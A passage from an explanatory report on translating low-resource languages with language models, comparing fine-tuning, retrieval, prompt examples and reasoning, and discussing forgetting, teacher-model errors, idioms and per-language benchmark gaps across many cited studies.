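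*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports broadly similar results from another AI judge, which ranked the competing systems within each language pair. GPT-5.5 is consistently near the top, while small untuned models such as GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3.5 9B are near the bottom. Two systems built for translation, Wayfinder and Lumen, are also near the top. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* describes Wayfinder as a combination of several models and Lumen as a specialised translation model. The judge ranked translations that people had written from scratch in the middle, which may mean that they were flawed or that the judge scores a different style more highly.

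The best human evaluation of leading models is from the previous year. Kocmi and colleagues report in their WMT25 findings that professional annotators rated the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro the best system overall, and that it won in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Most of the 36 teams that entered used language models, usually fine-tuned ones. Because Gemini's size is unknown, the result is better evidence of the quality of the best general-purpose models than of the effect of parameter count.

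In Tatar, too, the much larger untuned DeepSeek-V3.2 scored more than 11 chrF++ points higher than Khamis's fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B. The two models were tested on different sentences, but it is hard to explain the gap by that alone.

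## Which errors does fine-tuning remove, leave or introduce?

Fine-tuning works best on errors that every training example helps to correct, such as writing in the wrong language or adding comments to a translation. It does much less for rare words, names and idioms, which appear in few examples or none. It can also weaken abilities the model already had, such as switching between formal and informal wording. A better total score can hide these losses, because a model may make fewer mistakes overall but more of one kind.

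### Wrong language and unwanted comments

Song and colleagues print an untuned model's Luxembourgish translation of a sentence about "obligations that go beyond their development stage, responsibility and capabilities". The translation is mostly meaningless. The table compares some of the model's words with those in the reference translation.

| English | Untuned model | Reference |
|---|---|---|
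| obligations | *Obergrenzen* (German for "upper limits") | *Verflichtungen* |
| development stage | *Entwéckelungsschatz* (roughly "development treasure") | *Entwécklungsniveau* |
| capabilities | *Fähigkeeten* (a German word with a Luxembourgish ending) | *Fäegkeeten* |

The model then added a note in English that Luxembourgish is "a complex and nuanced language". Song and colleagues do not print a fine-tuned model's translation of the sentence, so we can't tell from this example which of these errors fine-tuning removed. But fine-tuning more than doubled Llama 3.2 3B's average grade for translation into Luxembourgish, so errors this severe probably became much rarer.

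Khamis describes a similar change in Tatar. After training on 7,995 synthetic pairs, Llama 3.3 70B correctly used Tatar forms in expressions of time and place, where untuned output had Turkish ones. It also stopped adding comments in English. Khamis gives no counts or example sentences, and it is unclear which untuned models wrote the Turkish forms. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that kept the two languages apart before tuning, so some of the Turkish forms may have come from other models. The version trained on only 1,193 pairs still produced some "broken" words.

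### What a small dataset can teach

The table shows roughly how many examples of different things a model would meet in the 86,000 words of synthetic Tatar.

| What the model has to learn | Expected examples |
|---|---|
| To write in Tatar, in the right script and without comments | 7,995 |
| A word that makes up one in 1,000 words | 86 |
| A word that makes up one in 10,000 words | 9 |
| A word that makes up one in 100,000 words | 1 |
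| A word that makes up one in a million words | Probably none |

A few thousand examples are therefore enough to teach a model which language and script to use and to correct its mistakes in the most common words, but too few for most of the vocabulary. Tatar words also take many endings, so nine examples of a noun may include nine different forms. Tuning can still help with a rare word that the model learned in pretraining, because a model that is more likely to write Tatar may choose the Tatar word over the Turkish one.

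Idioms are harder still, because a small dataset may contain many sentences about hands and feet but none with the Urdu idiom that uses them to describe panic. Training on those sentences could even make the model more likely to translate the idiom literally.

### Errors that remain in Faroese

Models still make many errors even after fine-tuning on 100,000 sentence pairs. In *Rethinking Low-Resource MT*, Scalvini, Debess and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-SW3 6.7B, a model built for the Nordic languages, on about 100,000 short English sentences with human translations into Faroese. They trained NLLB-200 1.3B, a translation-only model, on the same pairs and 70,000 synthetic ones. Two Faroese linguists then marked errors in how these three models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without fine-tuning, translated about 200 recent sentences. Each minor error counted as 1 point and each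 major error as 4.8.

| Model | Overall rating, out of 100 | Error points per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (untuned) | 87.7 | 2.3 |
| NLLB-200 1.3B (tuned) | 84.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-SW3 6.7B (tuned) | 78.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (tuned) | 75.3 | 6.3 |

The linguists often found mistranslated names and wrong endings, especially on adjectives. All the models tended to translate idioms word for word. Some also invented compounds that follow the rules of Faroese but that no one uses. One translation of "artificial intelligence" was *telduheimsniðgóðskapur*, which begins with the word for "computer".

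Claude and the tuned NLLB model had the same number of error points, but Claude left out less of the content. Three of NLLB's translations scored zero overall, while none of Claude's did. Among the tuned models, GPT-SW3 omitted the most.

The training data may explain some of the trouble with names. Most of it is human translation from English, so it probably contains little about Faroese institutions. A model that has never seen *Hagstova Føroya*, the official name of Statistics Faroe Islands, has to make up a translation.

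The linguists did not mark translations from the untuned versions of Llama, GPT-SW3 or NLLB, so their findings show which errors occur after tuning, but not whether tuning introduced any of them.

### Names in translations from Japanese

Google's human evaluation of TranslateGemma compared translations of the same texts before and after fine-tuning, and the same translator marked every model's version of a given document. For Japanese into English, the tuned 27-billion-parameter model had an error score of 13.4, worse than untuned Gemma 3's 11.6. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* attributes this to mistranslated names and says the other kinds of error became less common.

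The penalty for names must therefore have grown by more than the total difference, 1.8 points. If each wrong name counts as a major error worth 5 points, there was more than one additional wrong name for every three passages. These errors may involve fewer different names, because the texts include chapters of novels and a misread character's name can recur on every page.

Google's researchers do not explain why tuning had this effect. Japanese names are difficult because the same written characters can have several pronunciations, and a translator has to choose one when spelling the name in English. During reinforcement learning, MetricX and the model that marks errors evaluated the translation against the source without a reference, so they may have failed to penalize names that were plausible but wrong. A third reward, chrF, used a reference, but another model had generated it.

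The published results give a total for each of the ten language pairs but no breakdown by type of error. The translation of names could therefore have become worse in other pairs too, with improvements in other types of error offsetting it in the total.

### Idioms and literal wording

In the most direct test of idioms, fine-tuning did not make translations worse. In experiments first published in 2024, Stap fine-tuned several general-purpose models from 2023 on up to 89,000 human translations between English and German, Russian or Chinese, and tested them repeatedly during training. The largest model, LLaMA 65B, translated idioms about as literally as before, or less literally. Stap suggests that tuning helped because the original model handled idioms poorly.

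Later work found that the training data can itself make translations too literal. For *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had professional translators examine 500 examples from the data used to train ALMA, a family of translation models. In 40% of the English–Chinese examples and 34% of the German–English ones, more than a fifth of the text was unnatural, mostly because it followed the source too closely. Much of this data consists of human translations from standard translation tests, so training on human translations can also make a model's output too literal.

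In one example, a model translated "suffer" in "cats suffer night blindness" into Chinese as 遭受 (*zāoshòu*), which suits losses or disasters. When it polished the translation, it changed the word to 患上 (*huànshàng*), which is used for illnesses, so it could evidently produce the better word. When GPT-4 polished its own translations, the share of documents with a lot of unnatural wording fell from 43% to 25%. Asking for natural wording in the original request did not reliably help.

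Li and colleagues conclude that training on translations teaches models to stay too close to the source. Their controlled experiment supports this: when they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on polished versions of the same examples, both models wrote more naturally. However, ALMA 13B was less literal than the general-purpose models when translating into Chinese, with a lot of unnatural wording in 36% of documents, compared with 76% for Mistral 7B. That comparison does not isolate the effect of translation training, because the models also differ in other ways.

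Human evaluators also found problems with idioms, tone and formality in an early version of North Small Translate, which Kocmi and colleagues developed at Cohere. The researchers started with 50,000 English sentences containing idioms, some with plain-English paraphrases. They had models translate these into other languages and kept 512,000 of the translations that an AI judge rated highly. Their main results do not include a separate score for idioms, so the benefit is unclear. Because the method starts from English idioms, it would not teach a model what a Yoruba or Faroese idiom means.

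### What the model forgets

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when the damage is severe. Fine-tuning for translation adjusts the model to translate better, but it doesn't protect other abilities unless the training data includes examples of them.

Some of the lost abilities are useful for translation. German has formal and informal words for "you", and a user can show a model which to use by putting example translations in the prompt. With five informal examples, untuned LLaMA 7B chose the informal form 98% of the time. After Stap tuned it on 18,000 translations, this fell to 86%. The training data was mostly formal, so the model used the formal form more often, even when the examples were informal. Its COMET scores for German-to-English translation were still rising at that point.

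The tuned models also made less use of context. The German pronoun *er* means "he" when it refers to a man but "it" when it refers to a table, and the noun may be several sentences back. Falcon 40B chose correctly 91% of the time before tuning and 85% after tuning on 18,000 examples. Example translations in the prompt became less helpful for medical, legal and other technical texts. These losses generally grew with more training data and also occurred in the larger models.

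Stap reduced the losses by adding ordinary text in a single language, similar to the text used in pretraining. The next table shows how LLaMA 7B's accuracy changed after training on translations alone and after training on equal amounts of translations and ordinary text.

| Ability | Translations only | Translations and ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Using formal German when shown how | Down by up to 19.8 points | Down 2.5 |
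| Using informal German when shown how | Down by up to 11.0 points | Down 0.7 |
| Choosing pronouns from context, German to English | Down by up to 7.3 points | Up 2.1 |
| Choosing pronouns from context, Russian to English | Down by up to 7.5 points | Down 3.5 |

This did not lower translation quality. The average COMET score rose from 79.0 before tuning to 81.5 with 178,000 translations, and to 81.8 with 89,000 translations and the same amount of ordinary text. The gain was largest for English into Chinese, which made up little of LLaMA's pretraining data. Low-resource languages might benefit for the same reason, but Stap did not test any.

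### Is the forgetting small?

Song and colleagues conclude that tuning for Luxembourgish had a "minimal impact" on other abilities. They tested the models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English reading and reasoning tasks. The table shows the average score and the result on one of the tasks, CB, in which the model judges whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither.

| Model | Average | CB |
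|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, untuned | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned into Luxembourgish | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned into English | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B, untuned | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned into Luxembourgish | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned into English | 0.59 | 0.25 |

The averages fell by 3 to 8 points, which is more than minimal. On CB, both models tuned to translate into English did worse than random guessing among the three answers. They may have had trouble with the required answer format as well as with understanding the text. CB is also a very small test, so a few questions can change its score considerably. Some abilities survived, and Gemma's score for identifying causes and effects rose from 0.86 to about 0.90.

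To limit forgetting, Google's researchers mixed general instructions into TranslateGemma's training data, but these included no images. The 27-billion-parameter model still improved at translating text in photographs, with its MetricX error score falling from 2.03 to 1.58, while the 4-billion-parameter model stayed almost the same. The training therefore did not destroy the models' ability to read photographs, but the researchers did not report tests of other tasks, such as answering questions.

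Kocmi and colleagues also mixed in general instructions. They had found that a model trained on one fixed phrase for requesting translations became too dependent on it, so they used thousands of versions and translated these into all the supported languages.

To repair the damage that reinforcement learning had done in a few low-resource languages, researchers added a short final round of training on pairs of better and worse translations in those languages, with smaller changes to the parameters. The average score from an AI judge over 14 languages had fallen only from 80.1 to 80.0 after reinforcement learning, despite the damage in individual languages, and it rose to 81.8 after the final round.

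### Ten languages in one model

Training one model on several languages can also make its translations into some of them worse than those of a model trained on that language alone. The table compares Llama 3 8B models that Zebaze and colleagues trained on one language each with a single model they trained on all ten. It covers translation from English into five of the ten languages. Higher BLEU scores and lower MetricX scores are better.

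| English into | BLEU, separate | BLEU, together | MetricX, separate | MetricX, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 23.70 | 21.77 | 6.25 | 6.95 |
| Hausa | 19.65 | 18.22 | 5.20 | 6.05 |
| Igbo | 16.28 | 15.54 | 7.31 | 7.96 |
| Kinyarwanda | 11.76 | 9.76 | 9.91 | 12.96 |
| Nepali | 21.88 | 20.84 | 4.21 | 4.52 |

The combined model scored between 0.7 and 2.0 BLEU points lower than the separate models. Too little training is an unlikely explanation, since it trained for 100,000 steps, twice as many per language as the separate models. The drop was largest for Kinyarwanda, which had the least training data of the ten languages, so the other languages' data may have outweighed its own. Even so, the combined model translated into Kinyarwanda far better than the original Llama 3 8B.

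Stap found the opposite in later experiments covering 132 translation directions. Models tuned on the widest range of languages did best, even in directions that narrower training had covered, though the benefit levelled off as the number of languages grew. The two studies used different models and languages. Training on many languages may help when a model already handles them fairly well and mainly has to improve at translating, but if it has to learn ten unfamiliar vocabularies, they may compete for the same parameters.

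### Mistakes learned from a teacher

A model trained on another model's translations can learn the other model's mistakes. In the Luxembourgish study, bilingual speakers judged 92% of a sample of GPT-4o's translations into English to be fully correct. If the same rate held across all 621,033 examples, about 50,000 contained an error.

Whether a student model learns such errors depends partly on the student. With Llama 3.3 70B as the teacher, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.52 for translation into Luxembourgish on FLORES-200, while Gemma 2 2B scored 0.79. The Llama student was already more prone to endless repetition than Gemma, so repetitive examples in the teacher's data may have reinforced an existing weakness, but this can't be the whole explanation because it did no better with NLLB-200 as its teacher. Song and colleagues describe the repeated text as Luxembourgish. Their method only required the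 teacher to write English, and they do not explain how the repeated text got into the data. Starting each answer with "Here is the translation:" during training partly solved the problem.

A strong model's translations can be good enough to train on, even when they are into the low-resource language. *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o to translate European Parliament proceedings into seven such languages. The translations were generally of high quality, according to both human evaluation and automatic metrics.

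The type of error probably matters more than the number of errors. A student model will mostly learn the right word for "cucumber" if its teacher model translates it correctly nine times out of ten. But if the teacher always writes "tomato", the student learns that instead, and more data from the same teacher only reinforces the mistake. An AI judge may also miss the mistake if it has the same gap in its vocabulary, but a dictionary or a native speaker could catch it.

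## Is the ability missing, or present and not used?

Suppose a model translating into Wolof writes the word for "tomatoes" instead of "cucumbers", and after fine-tuning it writes the right word. The model may have learned the word during fine-tuning, or it may have learned it earlier and fine-tuning only made it more likely to use it, which researchers call eliciting an ability. If the model has already learned the word, a better prompt may be enough to elicit it. Otherwise, the word has to come from new data.

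The line between the two is not sharp, because a model may find the right concept and still fail to put it into the target language, as the translation barrier hypothesis proposes. Still, the two explanations predict different results:

| What researchers try | If the model lacks the words | If the model knows the words but does not use them |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a small dataset | Helps mainly with words in the dataset, and more data keeps helping | Helps a lot at first, then levels off |
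| Example translations in the prompt | Help mainly when they contain the needed words | Help even when they are about something else |
| Reasoning before answering | Helps little | Can help |

### Fine-tuning, retrieval or both

Alastruey and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on this question, comparing fine-tuning with retrieval-augmented translation. In retrieval, a program searches existing translations for sentences that share words with the sentence being translated and adds them to the prompt, without changing the model's parameters.

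The researchers chose 20 languages that their own model handled badly, including Wolof, Yoruba and Shan, and five moderately difficult ones with more data, such as Swahili and Burmese. They had between 11,000 and 300,000 translated examples per language, which they used both for fine-tuning and as the collection to search. They started from the original Llama 3.1 8B and from a version with Omnilingual MT's continued pretraining. The table shows chrF++ scores on BOUQuET.

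| Model | From English, 20 hardest | Into English, 20 hardest | Into English, 5 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.35 | 20.71 | 28.66 |
| Llama, retrieval | 17.50 | 22.93 | 31.07 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 19.37 | 26.39 | 38.82 |
| Llama, both | 20.11 | 27.94 | 40.93 |
| Continued pretraining | 24.12 | 29.92 | 48.43 |
| Continued pretraining, retrieval | 26.79 | 36.18 | 53.96 |
| Continued pretraining, fine-tuning | 28.91 | 29.03 | 42.69 |
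| Continued pretraining, both | 29.25 | 36.67 | 53.22 |

When the original Llama translated from English, retrieval added about 8 points and fine-tuning about 10, but the two together added only 11, so their benefits evidently overlap. Part of the shared benefit was probably just getting Llama to write in the requested language. Its starting score of 9.35 is about what unrelated sentences scored in the Uralic study, and it scored only 0.02 out of 1 on a measure that also checks the language of the output. Retrieval raised that second score to 0.10 and fine-tuning to 0.14. However, the retrieved sentences also contain useful words, so the gain from retrieval does not prove that Llama had already learned them.

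Continued pretraining helped more than fine-tuning or retrieval. Without any further help, the Llama version with continued pretraining translated better in both directions than the original Llama with both fine-tuning and retrieval. It had seen far more text in these languages and had a larger vocabulary of tokens. This favours the explanation that the ability was missing and had to be taught, since neither prompts nor moderate fine-tuning could make up for what the original Llama had not learned earlier.

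Yet fine-tuning raised the continued-pretraining version's score by almost 5 points when translating from English into the 20 hardest languages. The fine-tuning examples came largely from the collection the researchers had assembled for continued pretraining, so the model had probably already seen many of them. Either it had not fully learned them the first time, or fine-tuning brought out what it had learned.

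### When fine-tuning hides an ability

Fine-tuning also lowered the continued-pretraining version's score for translation from the five better-documented languages into English, from 48.43 to 42.69. Alastruey and colleagues suspect that repetition in the data caused the drop. Much of the data comes from the Bible and other texts that exist in many languages, so the model had to write the same English sentences over and over.

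However, the fine-tuned model had not lost its knowledge of these languages. With retrieved examples in the prompt, its score rose to 53.22, almost the same as the original model's 53.96 with retrieval. Examples should help any model, but they added 10.5 points after fine-tuning and only 5.5 before it. The extra 5 points nearly offset the drop caused by fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning had mostly made the model worse at using what it knew.

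Further training can sometimes make a model worse at a language. In *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?*, Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025) adapted three mostly English 2023 models to Hausa, Luganda, Kinyarwanda, Burmese and Thai, and tested them on tasks such as answering questions and summarising articles, not on translation. Putting examples in the prompt worked much better than training the models further on text or instructions in the language. The trained models more often gave answers outside the permitted options, and they had also become worse at predicting text in the language. These were small, old models, and a poor result after training may reflect the training method as much as the model's original knowledge.

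### Similar examples and random ones

Comparing similar examples with random ones helps separate the two explanations. A random example can show the model which language, script and style to use, but it will rarely contain the particular words needed to translate the next sentence.

In *Multilingual Communication in the Asylum Context*, Moerman, Tezcan and Macken (2026) compared examples found by search with examples chosen at random, using messages from Belgian reception centres for asylum seekers. They had only 358 translated sentences to choose from. For "You have an appointment at the medical unit on 2 October at 10:00", the search found a sentence about a dental appointment at the same time on the same day, while a random choice might be "Children's Choir On-Track". They gave 15 examples per sentence to TranslateGemma 27B and scored its translations with chrF.

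| From English into | No examples | Random examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 languages (average) | 55.8 | 59.1 | 62.1 |
| Pashto, Somali and Tigrinya (average) | 36.1 | 41.6 | 47.2 |
| Tigrinya | 14.0 | 21.2 | 30.0 |

Random examples produced about half of the improvement. That half fits fairly well with the idea that examples draw out an ability the model already has, although even a random message from a reception centre may contain a word needed to translate the next one. The other half depended on what the examples were about, so TranslateGemma probably didn't know some words or set phrases. These messages are unusually repetitive, so retrieval would probably help less with novels or news.

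The general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 65.4 when given 15 similar examples. ModernMT, a commercial translation system that adapts to the same 358 sentences, averaged a similar 66.6. In Tigrinya, Gemini scored higher, with 43.0 to ModernMT's 34.3. Moerman and colleagues did not test Gemini without examples, so its lead in Tigrinya may come from its earlier training, from better use of the examples, or from both. Bilingual experts had earlier judged ModernMT's Tigrinya too poor to give to asylum seekers, and nobody has yet checked whether Gemini's is good enough.

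### A thousand sentences, in training or in the prompt

Putting parts of a small dataset in the prompt can have nearly the same effect as fine-tuning on it. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma 3 27B on 1,012 sentence pairs to translate from English into Efik, a Nigerian language. They then gave both the tuned and untuned models up to 250 of those pairs as examples, chosen for their similarity to the sentence being translated. The table shows chrF++ scores.

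| Examples in the prompt | Untuned | Tuned on 250 pairs | Tuned on 1,012 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 24.1 | 27.3 |
| 5 | 25.5 | 26.3 | 28.5 |
| 25 | 28.4 | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| 250 | 29.3 | 29.4 | 30.1 |

Training on all 1,012 pairs raised the score by 7.5 points when the prompt had no examples, but by only 0.8 when it had 250. The untuned model with 25 examples also beat the best tuned model with none. Most of the gain from this fine-tuning was therefore temporary help that a prompt could also give, rather than a lasting command of Efik that the untuned model lacked.

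Both methods levelled off at around 30, and a thousand sentences were not enough for Gemma to match Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 33.5 with five examples. Gemini was probably better at Efik to begin with, or better at learning from examples.

### Dictionaries and grammar books

A language that a model has never seen is the clearest test of whether the model can be taught to translate, because it has no existing ability to elicit. Kalamang, a newly documented language, is close to this case. It has a 500-page grammar book, a dictionary and about 3,000 translated sentences, and earlier research had reported that a model could learn to translate it from the book alone. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the book helped by giving different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash and measuring chrF++ on 100 test sentences.

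| In the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Grammatical explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word notes | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A short selection of example sentences | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The whole book did little better than its annotated example sentences alone, which take up less than a quarter of it. For translation into Kalamang, a selection of about 800 words did better than either. A plain word list also helped more than the explanations. The explanations helped somewhat, but much of their effect may have come from the many Kalamang words they mention in passing. The pattern was similar for Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini had probably seen in training.

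Fine-tuning could teach the same material. When Aycock and colleagues trained NLLB-200 1.3B on the book's example sentences, it scored within 0.2 points of Gemini, which was given the whole book, for translation into Kalamang. The test has only 100 short, easy sentences, so a model could do well on it and still be far from knowing the language.

Grammar rules can help a model more when someone has already applied them to the sentence. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, tested translation into English from Xibe, which has about 30,000 speakers in north-western China, and Chintang, which has about 5,000 in Nepal. Linguists had marked the structure of every sentence by hand. In the basic version, the prompt contained dictionary entries and the grammar rules that apply to the sentence. In the other version, a program used the linguists' markings to turn the same rules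 into a step-by-step analysis, from single words to phrases to the whole sentence, with gaps for the model to fill in.

The researchers also trained models to write such analyses themselves. The next table gives an AI judge's scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for Qwen3-8B's translations from Chintang.

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Dictionary and grammar rules | 24.4 |
| Dictionary and a correct analysis | 45.6 |
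| Fine-tuned on translations | 28.7 |
| Fine-tuned to write an analysis first | 26.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 25.6 |

Qwen could use a correct analysis but could not learn to produce one. After a few hundred training steps, the models wrote analyses that looked right but connected the wrong words and chose the wrong dictionary meanings. Pei and colleagues conclude that the models may lack the knowledge needed to analyse these languages. The reinforcement learning was small in scale, so more training might have worked better. Being given a correct analysis also spared Qwen much of the work of translating, and few low-resource languages have linguists' annotations for the sentences people want to translate.

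These results support the teaching explanation for languages with very little text. The models could already combine words into an English sentence, but someone had to supply the facts about Kalamang or Chintang.

### Wrong hints about idioms

A model that relies on the prompt for its facts needs those facts to be right. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding correct or incorrect meanings of idioms to the prompt. The Finnish idiom *kankkulan kaivoon* literally means "to Kankkula's well" and is used for something that has gone down the drain. In the worst case, the prompt gave its meaning as "to good use".

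The table shows ratings from 0 to 3 for how well Qwen2.5-7B conveyed the idioms in English. For the trained versions, each training prompt gave an idiom with the opposite of its actual meaning, and the answer was a correct translation. This was meant to teach the model to ignore bad hints.

| Meaning in the prompt | French | French, trained | Hindi | Hindi, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
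| Correct | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Opposite | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Giving the model the correct meaning helped most in Hindi, so the model could express these idioms in English but often did not know what they meant. It also relied on the prompt more in Hindi. When the prompt gave the opposite meaning, the model adopted it in 74% of the Hindi sentences and 68% of the French ones, according to an AI judge. The model was more confident about these wrong translations than about those it made without a hint.

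Training made the model less likely to follow false hints, but also less likely to use correct ones. Sun and colleagues wrote the false hints on purpose, so the ratings do not measure how often a real search would return one. Real searches probably return false hints more often for languages with few reliable dictionaries.

The results of ordinary fine-tuning on idioms, without hints, suggest the same thing. It raised the French rating from 1.5 to 1.9 but left the Hindi rating at 0.8. Qwen may have known more French idioms than it used, but not have learned the Hindi ones. However, the Hindi training set had only 507 sentences, half as many as the French one, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

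### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps add no outside information, so any improvement has to come from knowledge the model already had. In Tencent's tests, for example, Gemma 4 31B translated lower-resource languages better when it reasoned first, so its direct answers evidently didn't use all of its knowledge of those languages.

Qian and Scherrer found that reasoning models tend to write more when their tokens cover the target language poorly, though the correlation was weak, at about −0.3. They then compared each reasoning model with a similar one that answers directly, recording for each language pair how long the model reasoned and how much its COMET score differed from the direct model's. A positive correlation in this table means reasoning helped more where the model reasoned longer.

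| Reasoning model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.57 |
| K2-Think-V2 | 0.07 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 32B | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | −0.98 |

For the two Qwen3 models, longer reasoning went with better translations, especially into Tamil. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, it went with worse translations, and the other three models showed no clear relationship. Some models add explanations to their translations, which distorts COMET scores and may explain part of the difference between models. A model may also reason at length because it is stuck. The test provides little evidence about the smallest languages, because Tamil and Hebrew were the only poorly covered languages the models had to translate into.

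In the tests by Sun and colleagues, reasoning had almost no effect on idioms when the prompt gave no hint. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.4 when it answered directly and 1.5 when it reasoned, and its Hindi rating stayed at 1.3. When the prompt gave the opposite meaning, reasoning lowered the average from 0.8 to 0.4. The model's reasoning sometimes included the observation that the hint did not fit, but its answer followed the hint anyway. The attempt to steer models towards memory or reasoning on MIDI also gained only about a point, so the models may not have much unused knowledge of idioms.

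### Some text and almost none

How well each explanation fits depends largely on how much of the language the model has already learned. Lu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash up to 1,000 randomly chosen examples in ten languages that are rare in training data. The table shows chrF++ scores for translation from English into five of these languages.

| Language | 5 examples | 50 examples | 1,000 examples |
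|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritian Creole | 58.3 | 59.7 | 60.8 |
| Sudanese Arabic | 44.3 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| Efik | 31.9 | 34.0 | 35.6 |
| Tamazight | 28.7 | 31.1 | 38.2 |
| Oro | 23.3 | 31.6 | 42.9 |

Gemini already wrote Mauritian Creole and Sudanese Arabic fairly well after five examples, and the next 995 added only about 3 points. These languages are close to French and Arabic, so Gemini could draw on what it had learned from those major languages. Gemini's score in Oro, a small Nigerian language, kept rising and nearly doubled, as one would expect if the model was learning vocabulary from the prompt. Tamazight shows both effects. It gained more than any other language from the first example, perhaps because that example showed that the translation should be in the Tifinagh alphabet, and its score was still rising at 1,000 examples. Efik fits neither pattern well, since its score was low and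 more examples raised it only slightly.

When a language or a close relative has a fair amount of text available, much of the early improvement from fine-tuning seems to come from getting the model to use what it already knows. A few examples, a small dataset or some reasoning may be enough to do this. Rare words and idioms are an exception, because the model may never have learned them.

For a language with almost no text, a prompt or a small dataset can get the model to use the right language and script, but most of the vocabulary has to come from outside. Retrieval can supply it only if there are relevant examples to find. In another test by Alastruey and colleagues, retrieval raised Llama 3 70B's chrF++ score by 3.5 points for languages with at least 30,000 examples to search, and by less than 1 point for the rest. Aycock and colleagues recommend that data collection for such languages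 focus on translated sentences rather than grammatical descriptions. The results for Chintang suggest that good grammatical analysis could also help, but only once a program can analyze new sentences well.

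## Does strong general ability predict reliable behaviour in a given language?

General-purpose models also answer questions, solve problems and write letters, and how well they do these things varies by language too. General ability here means performance on standard tests, which often average over many languages or use multiple-choice questions. Reliability means how rarely a model fails at ordinary requests in one language. The two are related, since a model that cannot understand Yoruba will not write a good Yoruba letter, but a model that scores very well on a Yoruba exam may still write a bad letter.

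### Exam scores by language

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers, gives results for Claude models from 2026 on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages. It reports each model's score in each language as a percentage of that model's score in English.

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
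| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Fable 5.2 does almost as well in Yoruba as in English, while Haiku 5.5 scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English. In Spanish, the two models are less than two points apart, so a Spanish test would not reveal the difference in Yoruba. Anthropic ran all the models at their highest reasoning setting, and they might score lower at quicker settings.

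Many published results are averages, which can hide poor performance in a single language. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on the same 42 languages. A model that scored 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the last one would have the same average.

Multiple choice also makes a weak model look better than it is. Suppose a model gets 90% of four-option questions right in English and 45% in another language, half its English score. If it guesses at random whenever it can't work out the answer, it answers about 87% of the questions without guessing in English and 27% in the other language, which is less than a third as many. Multiple-choice questions also test only whether the model can read the language, not whether it can write it. GPT-5 drafted Yoruba dialogues so poor that native speakers rewrote nearly all of them.

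Test questions may suit a language badly because most are translated from English. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) cites research in which scores on tests adapted to a country correlated with human judgements of the models at 0.68, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 for translated tests. For *Global PIQA* (2025), native speakers of more than 100 language varieties wrote new questions about everyday physical tasks. Models did well on average, but their accuracy was up to 37% lower in some languages with less available text.

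### What native speakers find

Native speakers can rate the same model's translations very differently in two languages. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), three speakers of each language rated translations of 50 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, and Fongbe is a smaller language spoken mainly in Benin.

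| Model | Hausa | Fongbe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.46 | about 1.0 |
| Claude | 4.19 | 1.03 |
| Gemini | 3.37 | 2.20 |

Gemini did worst in Hausa and best in Fongbe, so a Fongbe speaker relying on the Hausa results would have picked the wrong model. Even Gemini's Fongbe was too poor to use. In Hausa, automatic metrics ranked Claude first, but the speakers preferred GPT-4o.

Fluent writing is also a poor sign of a model's knowledge of its subject. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), native speakers graded eight models' answers to open questions, with up to 2 points for the quality of the Igbo and separate scores for the truth and depth of the content. GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.3 70B and AfriqueQwen 14B, a model adapted to African languages, scored between 1.74 and 2.00 for language. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about five times higher for knowledge than any of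 them. These are mostly older models, and newer ones may be more knowledgeable.

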